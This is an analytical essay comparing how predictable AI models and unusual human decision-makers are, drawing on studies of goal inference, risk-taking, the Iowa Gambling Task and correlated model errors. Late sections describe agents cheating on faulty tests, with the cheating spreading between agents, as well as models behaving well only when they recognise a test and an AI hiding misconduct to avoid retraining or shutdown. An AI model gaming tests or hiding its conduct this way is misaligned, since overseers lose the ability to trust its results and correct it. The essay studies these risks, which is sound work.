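Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied methods that infer goals from behaviour by assuming how the two are linked. They found that very mild errors in this assumption can cause very large errors in the inferred goals. Observers could easily get the link wrong for a language model. Suppose a model picks supplier A over supplier B 70% of the time, and an observer concludes that it prefers A. If A was always listed last and the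 model tends to pick the last option, it might actually prefer B. Swapping the order would expose the error, but only an observer who suspected this bias would think to do it.

A biased agent can behave just like an unbiased agent in different circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly tries several options, and an AI that sees only which option the user picks. If one option works 80% of the time and another 40%, but the user fails to notice half of all successes, the options will seem to work 40% and 20% of the time. The user's choices will then follow the same pattern as those of an accurate user whose options really do work 40% and 20% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. No test based on the choices alone can tell the two users apart better than guessing, however long the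 record.

The mathematics applies equally to a person watching an AI. It only works if the results are hidden, because an observer who could count the real successes would know which of the two worlds the user was in.

### What a record can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict by assuming that an agent is competent and recording the results of its decisions as well as the decisions themselves. They assume that the agent has an internal model of how the world works, that it chooses whatever is best according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent trained. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve but can't see its internal model.

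Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for a new situation:

- An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision.
- An agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

Weak predictability may be enough for safety. If an agent has ten options and one would be a disaster, people mainly need to know that it won't choose that one.

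Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on hidden traits such as fitness. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works among its usual patients. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Two internal models, here called pro-A and pro-B after the treatment they favour for these new patients, both fit everything the AI has ever done or seen:

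| Hidden type (20% of patients each) | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, pro-B model | What works with the drug, pro-A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate | | A 0.4, B 0.6 | A 0.2, B 0.8 | A 0.8, B 0.4 |

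The models agree about every patient without the drug. With the drug, an AI that has the pro-B model will prescribe B, and one that has the pro-A model will prescribe A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already healthy, and the record shows that A works for half of them and B for all of them. But nobody has ever seen the other 60% of patients with healthy blood pressure. Each treatment might work for all of them or none of them, which leaves wide ranges:

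- A's success rate with the drug is between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.
- B's success rate with the drug is between 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

An observer can rule out a decision only when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure instead of 40%, with the same success rates among them, B would work for at least 80% of all patients and A for at most 60% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). The observer could then be sure that the AI would not prescribe A. This holds whenever more than two thirds of the patients have healthy blood pressure. If B worked only ten percentage points more often than A among those patients, the threshold would be about 91%. The record therefore supports firm predictions mainly for situations that were already common in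 it.

Seeing the agent perform competently in several environments narrows the range of what it might do next. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, they cannot rule out any decision, however long the record is. A record of decisions and outcomes can never settle some questions, such as whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another social group.

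### What unknown biases would add

Bellot and colleagues' basic results concern a nearly idealised agent, so they qualify Armstrong's third premise. Even an agent with no biases can be unpredictable in a new situation if its beliefs are hidden.

They relax the assumption of perfect choice by allowing for an agent that reliably rejects an option only when another is better by some margin. In the version with 80% of patients, B is sure to be better than A by at least 0.2. If the AI can overlook differences of up to 0.3, the observer can no longer rule out that it will choose A.

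They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something close to the intended goal, such as its own idea of health. Suppose that when the medical test shows a patient is healthy, the AI's idea agrees at least 90% of the time. In the original example, the observer could be sure that the AI rated B no more than 0.4 below A. Here that limit rises to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the record gives no information about the AI's choice.

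A margin for small differences doesn't cover a systematic bias in an unknown direction. An AI that favours whichever treatment is listed first might prescribe A even when its own model rates B far higher. An observer who knew about this bias could allow for it, but one who didn't would face Mindermann and Armstrong's problem as well as the hidden internal model, and would have to reconsider decisions that competence alone had ruled out. Unknown biases therefore make an agent harder to predict than an idealised agent with the same hidden beliefs, but how much harder depends on how strong the biases are and how often the agent's past behaviour would already have revealed them.

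### How people generalise from a few answers

Most people who use AI see a few of its answers and guess how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of these guesses, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

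For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their guesses, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change them. The guesses followed a pattern that a small language model could learn. Wrong answers tended to change people's expectations more than right ones did.

These guesses can make a more capable model perform worse in use. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tests the arithmetic-only model learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the more capable model solve multivariable problems reasonably assumes it can also do arithmetic and single-variable calculus. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

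Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their actual answers. They did this for users who would rely on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, and for cautious users who needed 99% confidence because mistakes were costly. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Users who need 50% confidence | Users who need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
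| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% level and the worst at the 99% level, where a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. Its successes made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. But the differences at the 99% level were small, and the expectations came from a small model trained on participants' guesses, not from people who had used GPT-4. Each guess was based on only one answer from a model. All eight models are now old, so the scores illustrate the problem but don't measure current systems.

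### Later experiments on people's expectations

People may generalise badly because they expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for a machine too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that were harder for people, although they relied on this difficulty about half as much as when predicting another person's answers.

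In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". With ten problems of each type, using the AI for everything would give about 13.2 correct answers and the best policy 14.4, so the mistake was common but had a small effect.

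*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that someone who can define a metaphor can normally recognise one, but models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that people who understood the concept would find easy.

Not every experiment finds that people judge a machine by human standards. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to draw diagrams. They made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The tendency that Dreyfuss and Raux found may depend on the task.

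The clearest evidence that strangeness itself makes an agent hard to predict comes from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,250 people saw social media posts ranked by one of 25 hidden algorithms. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time if the algorithm used a single familiar idea and applied it roughly as people would, but only 54% of the time otherwise, which is barely better than guessing.

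An algorithm's complexity made little difference to how well people predicted it. They could predict a large language model that ranked posts by how factual they sounded, but not trivial rules that counted commas or odd digits. This counts against the commenter on Armstrong's post who expected simple heuristics to be easy for outsiders to predict. Participants who completely worked out an algorithm's rule were right 97.5% of the time, so the difficulty was in thinking of the rule rather than applying it. However, they had only about 20 minutes and could not try out posts of their own. A professional tester without those limits might discover the comma rule quickly.

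### Testing in the new situation

The limits above apply to observers who have only a record of past behaviour. Developers of the medical AI could add the new situation to that record by giving it simulated patients who take the second drug and seeing what it prescribes. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes systematically mapping each model's uneven abilities, which would show testers where one success does not reliably predict the next.

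*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that an observer can recover a rational agent's goals, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that work differently enough. But Mindermann and Armstrong warn that even many environments may not be enough when the agent's biases are unknown.

Interfering with what an agent experiences can expose some biases. Biechy and colleagues do this by making an option fail repeatedly. Suppose an agent has seen a tool work nine times and fail once, and so expects it to work 90% of the time. After 30 forced failures, an unbiased agent should expect it to work 22.5% of the time (9 in 40) and will probably try something else. An agent with a strong confirmation bias (a tendency to explain away evidence against what it believes) might count every failure as a success and keep using the tool.

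The method doesn't work for every bias. It would not detect the bias of the user who overlooks half of all successes, because that user recognises failures perfectly well. Tests also have to include the situation that matters, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Looking inside the system

A developer who could read the medical AI's internal model could check what it predicts will happen to types 2, 3 and 5 without waiting for a patient on the second drug. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence about what an agent represents internally, so that researchers can judge its decisions against its own beliefs as well as the facts. If an agent walks into a wall that is missing from its internal map, the map is wrong, but the agent's goal and planning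 may be sound.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can't be sure that an AI will answer honestly when they ask what it believes. Suppose they train an AI to report whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The AI might learn to report what it believes about the code, or to report what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both approaches get perfect scores. Their answers would differ only later, when the code contains a fault that the AI can detect and the engineer would miss.

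Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an AI system learns to be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the network, although today's tools for reading networks are slow and can misidentify patterns.

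### Knowing how the system was trained

Information about training can supply some of the assumptions that people otherwise take from human psychology. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour whose goals are already known, to infer the goals behind new behaviour. The method doesn't need a theory of the agent's biases, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred goals even from very poor performances. But the new behaviour must come from the same kind of agent acting in the same kind of way, so a change in the agent's biases could make the inferences wrong.

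The method was designed for machines that need to learn what people want. Developers could also try it on AI systems, since they choose the goals they train those systems to pursue. But Friedl and colleagues prove that two goals can call for identical behaviour throughout training and very different behaviour afterwards. The system may therefore have learned a different goal from the one developers wrote down, and a method that assumes the two are the same would then be using the wrong goal.

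Training data are useful even when the goal is uncertain, because they show which situations the record leaves out. Someone who had seen the medical AI's data would know that 60% of its patients had never had healthy blood pressure. They could not work out from this which treatment the AI would choose for patients on the second drug, but they would know to test the AI on those patients first.

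## An AI compared with an unusual human decision-maker

Armstrong's fourth premise is that the harder an AI is to predict, the harder it is to keep safe. But people already put eccentric, reckless and impaired individuals in charge of companies, armies and countries, and have built safeguards against them. If an AI with unfamiliar biases is no harder to predict than such a person, similar safeguards might work for both.

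Suppose researchers give a task to a few hundred people. A person is unusual if they score far from the average, for example more than two standard deviations away, as about 1 in 20 people do when scores follow a bell curve. An AI that does the same task can score like most people, like an unusual person, or outside the range of everyone tested. It might score within the human range on one trait and outside it on another.

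### The Iowa Gambling Task

Typical people, patients with brain damage and language models have all done the Iowa Gambling Task. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed it to detect a problem that ordinary tests missed (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes had normal intelligence but kept making decisions that harmed them. One, known as E.V.R., got a perfect score on a standard test of flexible thinking.

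Each player borrows $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time, without knowing that the game will stop after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a fine:

| Deck | Payment per card | Fines over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, $1,250 in all | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but large, $1,250 in all | −$250 |
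| C | $50 | Frequent, $250 in all | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare but larger, $250 in all | +$250 |

A player's score is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B. The 44 healthy adults tried every deck, returned to A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The six patients with frontal damage kept going back to A and B. Like everyone else, they avoided a deck after a big fine, but they came back to it after a few cards. E.V.R. repeated the task over the following months and never improved, while healthy players got better with practice.

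E.V.R. was therefore an unusual but predictable decision-maker. Anyone who had watched his first game could predict how he would play his fourth. This did not make him fit to manage money, but others could work out which decisions to keep away from him.

Players can get a bad score for different reasons. Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues (2004), in *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders*, separated the reasons by fitting a formula to the choices of ten groups:

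new expectation of a deck = old expectation + φ × (value of the latest card − old expectation)

φ is the fraction of a player's expectation for a deck that comes from the latest card, so if φ is 0.5, that card accounts for half. Two other numbers measure how much the player weighs gains against losses and how consistently the player picks the deck that looks best. The patients with frontal damage had a high φ and chose erratically. Long-term cocaine users gave extra weight to gains, and people with Parkinson's disease gave extra weight to losses.

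Yechiam, Kanz and colleagues found in *Neurocognitive deficits related to poor decision-making in people behind bars* that prisoners convicted of assault or murder tended to choose inconsistently and focus on immediate outcomes, much like patients with frontal brain damage.

### Language models on the same task

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the task to 120 people and five models. All five models scored better than the people. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two good decks 62% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and about 96% or 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

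Li and colleagues fitted a related formula, in which a gain of x points has the value x^α and a loss of x points has the value −λx^α. In every round, the player keeps a share A of the old expectation for each deck and adds the value of any new outcome from that deck. Both papers call their memory parameter a "learning rate", but a high φ means a short memory and a high A means a long one.

| What the number measures | People: average (standard deviation) | Five models: range of averages | Distance from the human average, in human standard deviations |
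|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (A) | 0.71 (0.13) | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.2 to 2.2 above |
| Consistency of choice | 0.41 (0.30) | 0.41 to 0.90 | 0 to 1.6 above |
| Weight of losses (λ) | 1.10 (1.15) | 0.72 to 1.87 | 0.3 below to 0.7 above |
| Sensitivity to the size of outcomes (α) | 0.32 (0.12) | 0.82 to 0.95 | 4.1 to 5.2 above |

By the definition above, the models are within the human range for consistency and for the weight they give to losses. They are near the edge of that range for memory and clearly outside it for sensitivity to size. Every model had a higher α in every run than any of the 120 people.

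A win ten times as large counts only about twice as much (10^0.32) for the average person, about nine times as much for GPT-4o, and ten times as much for a player who simply wants the most points. The models fell outside the human range, closer to the points-maximising player, so someone who knew the payoffs and expected good play would have predicted most of their choices.

The models also rely less on recent outcomes than typical people do, whereas the patients with frontal damage rely on them more. In Li and colleagues' study, an outcome from ten rounds ago keeps about 3% of its original weight for the average person and about 80% for DeepSeek-R1.

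But the payoffs do not predict how a model will choose between decks C and D, which pay equally well on average. People split their choices almost evenly between the two. In the last ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose D 88% of the time and o4-mini chose C 80% of the time, so anyone who predicted one model's choices from the other's would have been wrong.

The procedures differed in ways that could exaggerate the gap between people and models. Bechara and colleagues' players used real cards and were up to 84 years old. Li and colleagues' players were mostly about 20 and opened treasure chests on a computer for 80 rounds. Before every choice, the models received a written list of all their past choices and results, but people had to remember theirs. In the original study, even people with superior memories could not work out each deck's net result as they played, so people given a written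 record might choose more like the models.

The fitting method also pulls individual estimates towards the average of their group. This makes the human range look narrower than it is and can make the models seem further outside it than they are. All five models are well behind today's best.

### Taking risks

Whether an agent looks reckless can depend on its goal. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, players saw ten boxes in two colours, guessed which colour hid a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. When the colours were split six to four, people typically bet about a quarter of their points, and they bet more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds.

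Psychologists associate a failure to adjust bets with addiction and depression in people, but for the models it was close to the strategy with the highest expected score. If a player starts with 100 points and bets 95% of their current points in each of eight rounds, with a 60% chance of winning an amount equal to the bet, they end with about 402 points on average. However, 89% of the time they end with fewer than 14. An employer who saw only the high average might put an agent that bets this way in charge of a pension fund, without realizing that it would probably lose most of the money.

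In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) distinguished between misjudging a danger and being willing to accept it. They asked 100 people and six models to steer a drone in wind, sort emergency patients by urgency and invest money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly the participant acted at a given rating. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models all fell in a narrow band near the human average.

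Five of the six models also ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Armstrong feared this kind of bias, which changes with the subject, but only one model showed it.

The narrow band is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sun and colleagues compared six models with 100 people. Six people picked at random would, on average, span only about half the range that 100 people do. The result also conflicts somewhat with a related experiment. Eric Jing Du, who worked on the study, says in the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (October 2026) that the experiment found big variation among models, as there is among people. Du's team also hid the models' names and asked experts to rank them by riskiness from records of their decisions. According to a colleague of Du's, the team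 showed that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take. A model with an ordinary attitude to risk can therefore still surprise the person who relies on it.

### A race between AI companies

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared how people and models play a game about companies racing to develop AI. In each round, two players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 steps and pays more immediately. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the game has a 20% chance of ending. The player who is ahead wins 100 points but may then lose everything:

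chance of losing everything = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and ends with 59 points. A player who always chooses unsafe development wins 121.6 points before the risk is applied. With the risk included, that player averages 109 points if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 12 if it is 90%.

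Pham and colleagues sorted the games of 341 people from an earlier study into four patterns, and then assigned each model's games to the most similar pattern:

| Pattern | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious start | 39.0% | 99.2% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Aggressive start or copying the opponent | 49.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
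| Catching up | 5.6% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Persisting with the same choice | 5.6% | 0.8% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-nano fell into a single human pattern 99.2% of the time. Someone who knew this could predict its style of play far better than a randomly chosen person's.

However, this method could not have placed a model outside the human range, because it assigned every game to one of the human patterns, even when the match was poor. The patterns were also not sharply separated. A different method, which could leave a game unassigned, found eleven common patterns across people and models. People showed all eleven, but 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them, so that model may be much stranger than the table suggests.

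A model can also resemble people while reacting to different things. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next, but how far ahead or behind the model was best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. An opponent who changed tactics without changing that margin might get a reaction from a person but little from the model.

GPT-5-nano's place in the human range also depended on its instructions. In races with three to five players, it chose unsafe development in 20% of the rounds in which it led. This rose to 63% when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, and fell to 6% when the prompt described a cautious one. A user might accidentally make an AI more or less reckless by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas an employer can't change a reckless manager's character by adding one to the job description.

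### Needs, helpers and punishment

Safeguards against bad leaders rely on facts about people that gambling tasks don't measure. Even a very eccentric person gets tired, needs other people and usually fears pain and prison. Others share these needs and fears, so they can guess much of what the person will try to get or avoid. An AI might score near the human average on every task above and have none of these needs or fears.

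Human leaders also act through other people, who may refuse. Suppose a reckless minister's order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is about an 11% chance that all ten will obey (0.8¹⁰). If each tends to do what the others do, the chance is higher. An AI that can send payments and change records directly does not need the officials. If it delegates to copies of itself, they will probably judge the order much as it did. An organisation can require human approval, but it then loses some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

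The threat of punishment deters people who expect to lose more than they gain. An accountant who could steal $100,000, at a 30% risk of losing a career worth $1 million, has an expected loss of $300,000 and so should not steal it. But this calculation has little effect on someone guided by the last few outcomes, as the patients with frontal damage were, so the threat may be least effective for some of the people who most need to be deterred.

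Developers can threaten to retrain an AI or shut it down, but the threat will work only if the AI's goals give it a reason to avoid these outcomes. An AI with such a reason would also have a reason to hide its misconduct, as the accountant does, and nobody can assume it would make the same mistakes as the accountant when hiding it.

### Thousands of tests

Testing is easier with an AI than with a person. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. The number comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be before a perfect record became unlikely:

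(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI passes 3,000 tests in a row, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Nobody can put a human job candidate through 3,000 emergencies, and people change as they practise, as Bechara and colleagues' healthy players did. By contrast, Sun and colleagues cleared each model's memory between trials, so every patient was new to it. After an accident, developers can rerun the model on the same input and change one detail at a time until they find the cause. They may also be able to inspect the network, although this is slow.

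The calculation holds only if the AI behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then provide any evidence, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence. People also behave better in a job interview than at work, but an employer can ask colleagues who have known them for years.

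### A thousand deciders or a thousand copies

An unusual person can hold only a few positions at once, but a company can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for. The AI can therefore do more harm on its worst day, even if its results on an average day are the same as the person's.

Suppose 1,000 decision-makers each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there will be about 10 failures a day, give or take 3. If they are copies that all fail on the same trigger, and the trigger occurs on 1% of days, all 1,000 will fail on those days and none will fail on the rest. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases. The independent decision-makers will almost never overwhelm an organisation that can cope with 50 failures at once, but the copies will overwhelm it on 1% of days.

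Most real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two deciders' failures, the typical deviation from the average is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32.

Copies of an AI don't always act together, because they receive different inputs and the random choice of words can lead them to different decisions. For many copies to act together, a shared trigger has to reach them at once, such as a date, a news story or a change in widely used software. People also fail together, for example in a bank run, but copies have the advantage that a developer who finds a fault can correct all of them at the same time.

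### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from several companies gives an organisation less protection against shared triggers than it might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

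Kim and colleagues did not give people the questions they gave the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who answered wrongly would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The study shows that different models don't fail independently, but it doesn't show that they are more alike than people are.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each invited the top quarter of applicants for an interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, about 20% of them got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of these shared rejections could be correct, since 20 good recruiters would also reject many of the same unsuitable people. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has fewer chances to find an employer who disagrees.

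Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

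Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the correlation between pairs of models can hide the risk that all of them fail. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. Either of these situations is possible:

- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is wrong.
- On a quarter of the questions all three are right, and on the rest exactly two are wrong.

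All three models fail together on 25% of questions in one of these situations and never in the other, but checking the models only in pairs would not reveal this difference.

Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few joint failures, and errors in the answer key could explain some of them. If the result holds elsewhere, an organisation that measures only how often pairs of models fail together will underestimate the chance that its backups all fail at once.

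### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also start to fail together because they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

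When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did. Fewer cheated when the teammate's cheat was rejected, but 34% still did after an AI reviewer had turned down almost every cheat in their shared record. Even without a teammate, 44% cheated when given a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

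Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid programmed one agent to always cheat, 64 always submitted honest work, and the other 191 were free to choose. Because 7% of agents cheated when alone, a tester might have expected about 13 of the 191 to cheat. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, about 57 (30%) were cheating. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

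A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed most of this. But the results count against the idea that AI subordinates never refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, the cheating did not last, and all the agents followed the rule on the next problem. The experiments show that these agents strongly influence one another, though every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. People also break rules more readily when they see others do so, and Vaid did not test any, so the results do not show that a human team would do better.

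### The best case for AI as the more predictable party

In Sun and colleagues' version of emergency triage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision every time it saw a similar level of danger. A hospital that wanted to use the model to sort patients by urgency could first test it on 20,000 past cases. If the model made no serious mistakes, the hospital could be fairly confident that such mistakes occurred less than once in 6,000 cases. It could then keep using the exact version it had tested.

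No human candidate can offer comparable evidence, and an unusual one might become more erratic after a sleepless night or a divorce. The hospital also wouldn't need to understand the model's biases. If the model gave too little weight to the word "dizzy", testing it on past cases would reveal the mistake, even if no doctor had ever made it. Grok 4 was much less consistent on this task, making its most common decision only 66% of the time at a given level of danger, but the hospital would discover this before any patient was affected.

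On this view, an AI's unfamiliar biases are a much bigger problem for people who try to predict its behavior by imagining what they would do in its place than for people who measure what it does.

### The best case for AI as the less predictable party

The hospital has evidence only about patients like those in its records, so if a new disease appears, it can't tell from that evidence how either the doctor or the model will respond. But it knows that the doctor is human, which rules out many possible responses. A person who is very unusual in one trait is still similar to other people in most others, so even a very odd doctor is unlikely to send every patient home because someone changed the wording of a form.

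Nobody can make the same inference about an AI. The five models in Li and colleagues' study weighted losses as people do but judged the size of outcomes in a way that none of the people did. So even if an AI falls within the human range on the traits researchers have measured, that is little evidence about its other traits. GPT-5-nano also stopped playing cautiously when its prompt described a bolder executive.

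This ignorance is more dangerous when many copies of a model are in use. If one doctor misjudges the new disease, colleagues may notice and the next hospital may do better, but 1,000 hospitals using the same model may all make the mistake on the same day. Models that read one another's notes could also pass on a mistake that none of them made in testing.

The argument that an AI is more predictable than an unusual human is stronger when a single model does a stable job that its users can test in full, and weaker when many copies work in changing conditions, where rare failures matter most. Because AI systems are easy to copy, successful ones are likely to move from the first situation to the second. A hospital's good results with one model would then be weak evidence of what happens when every hospital adopts it.
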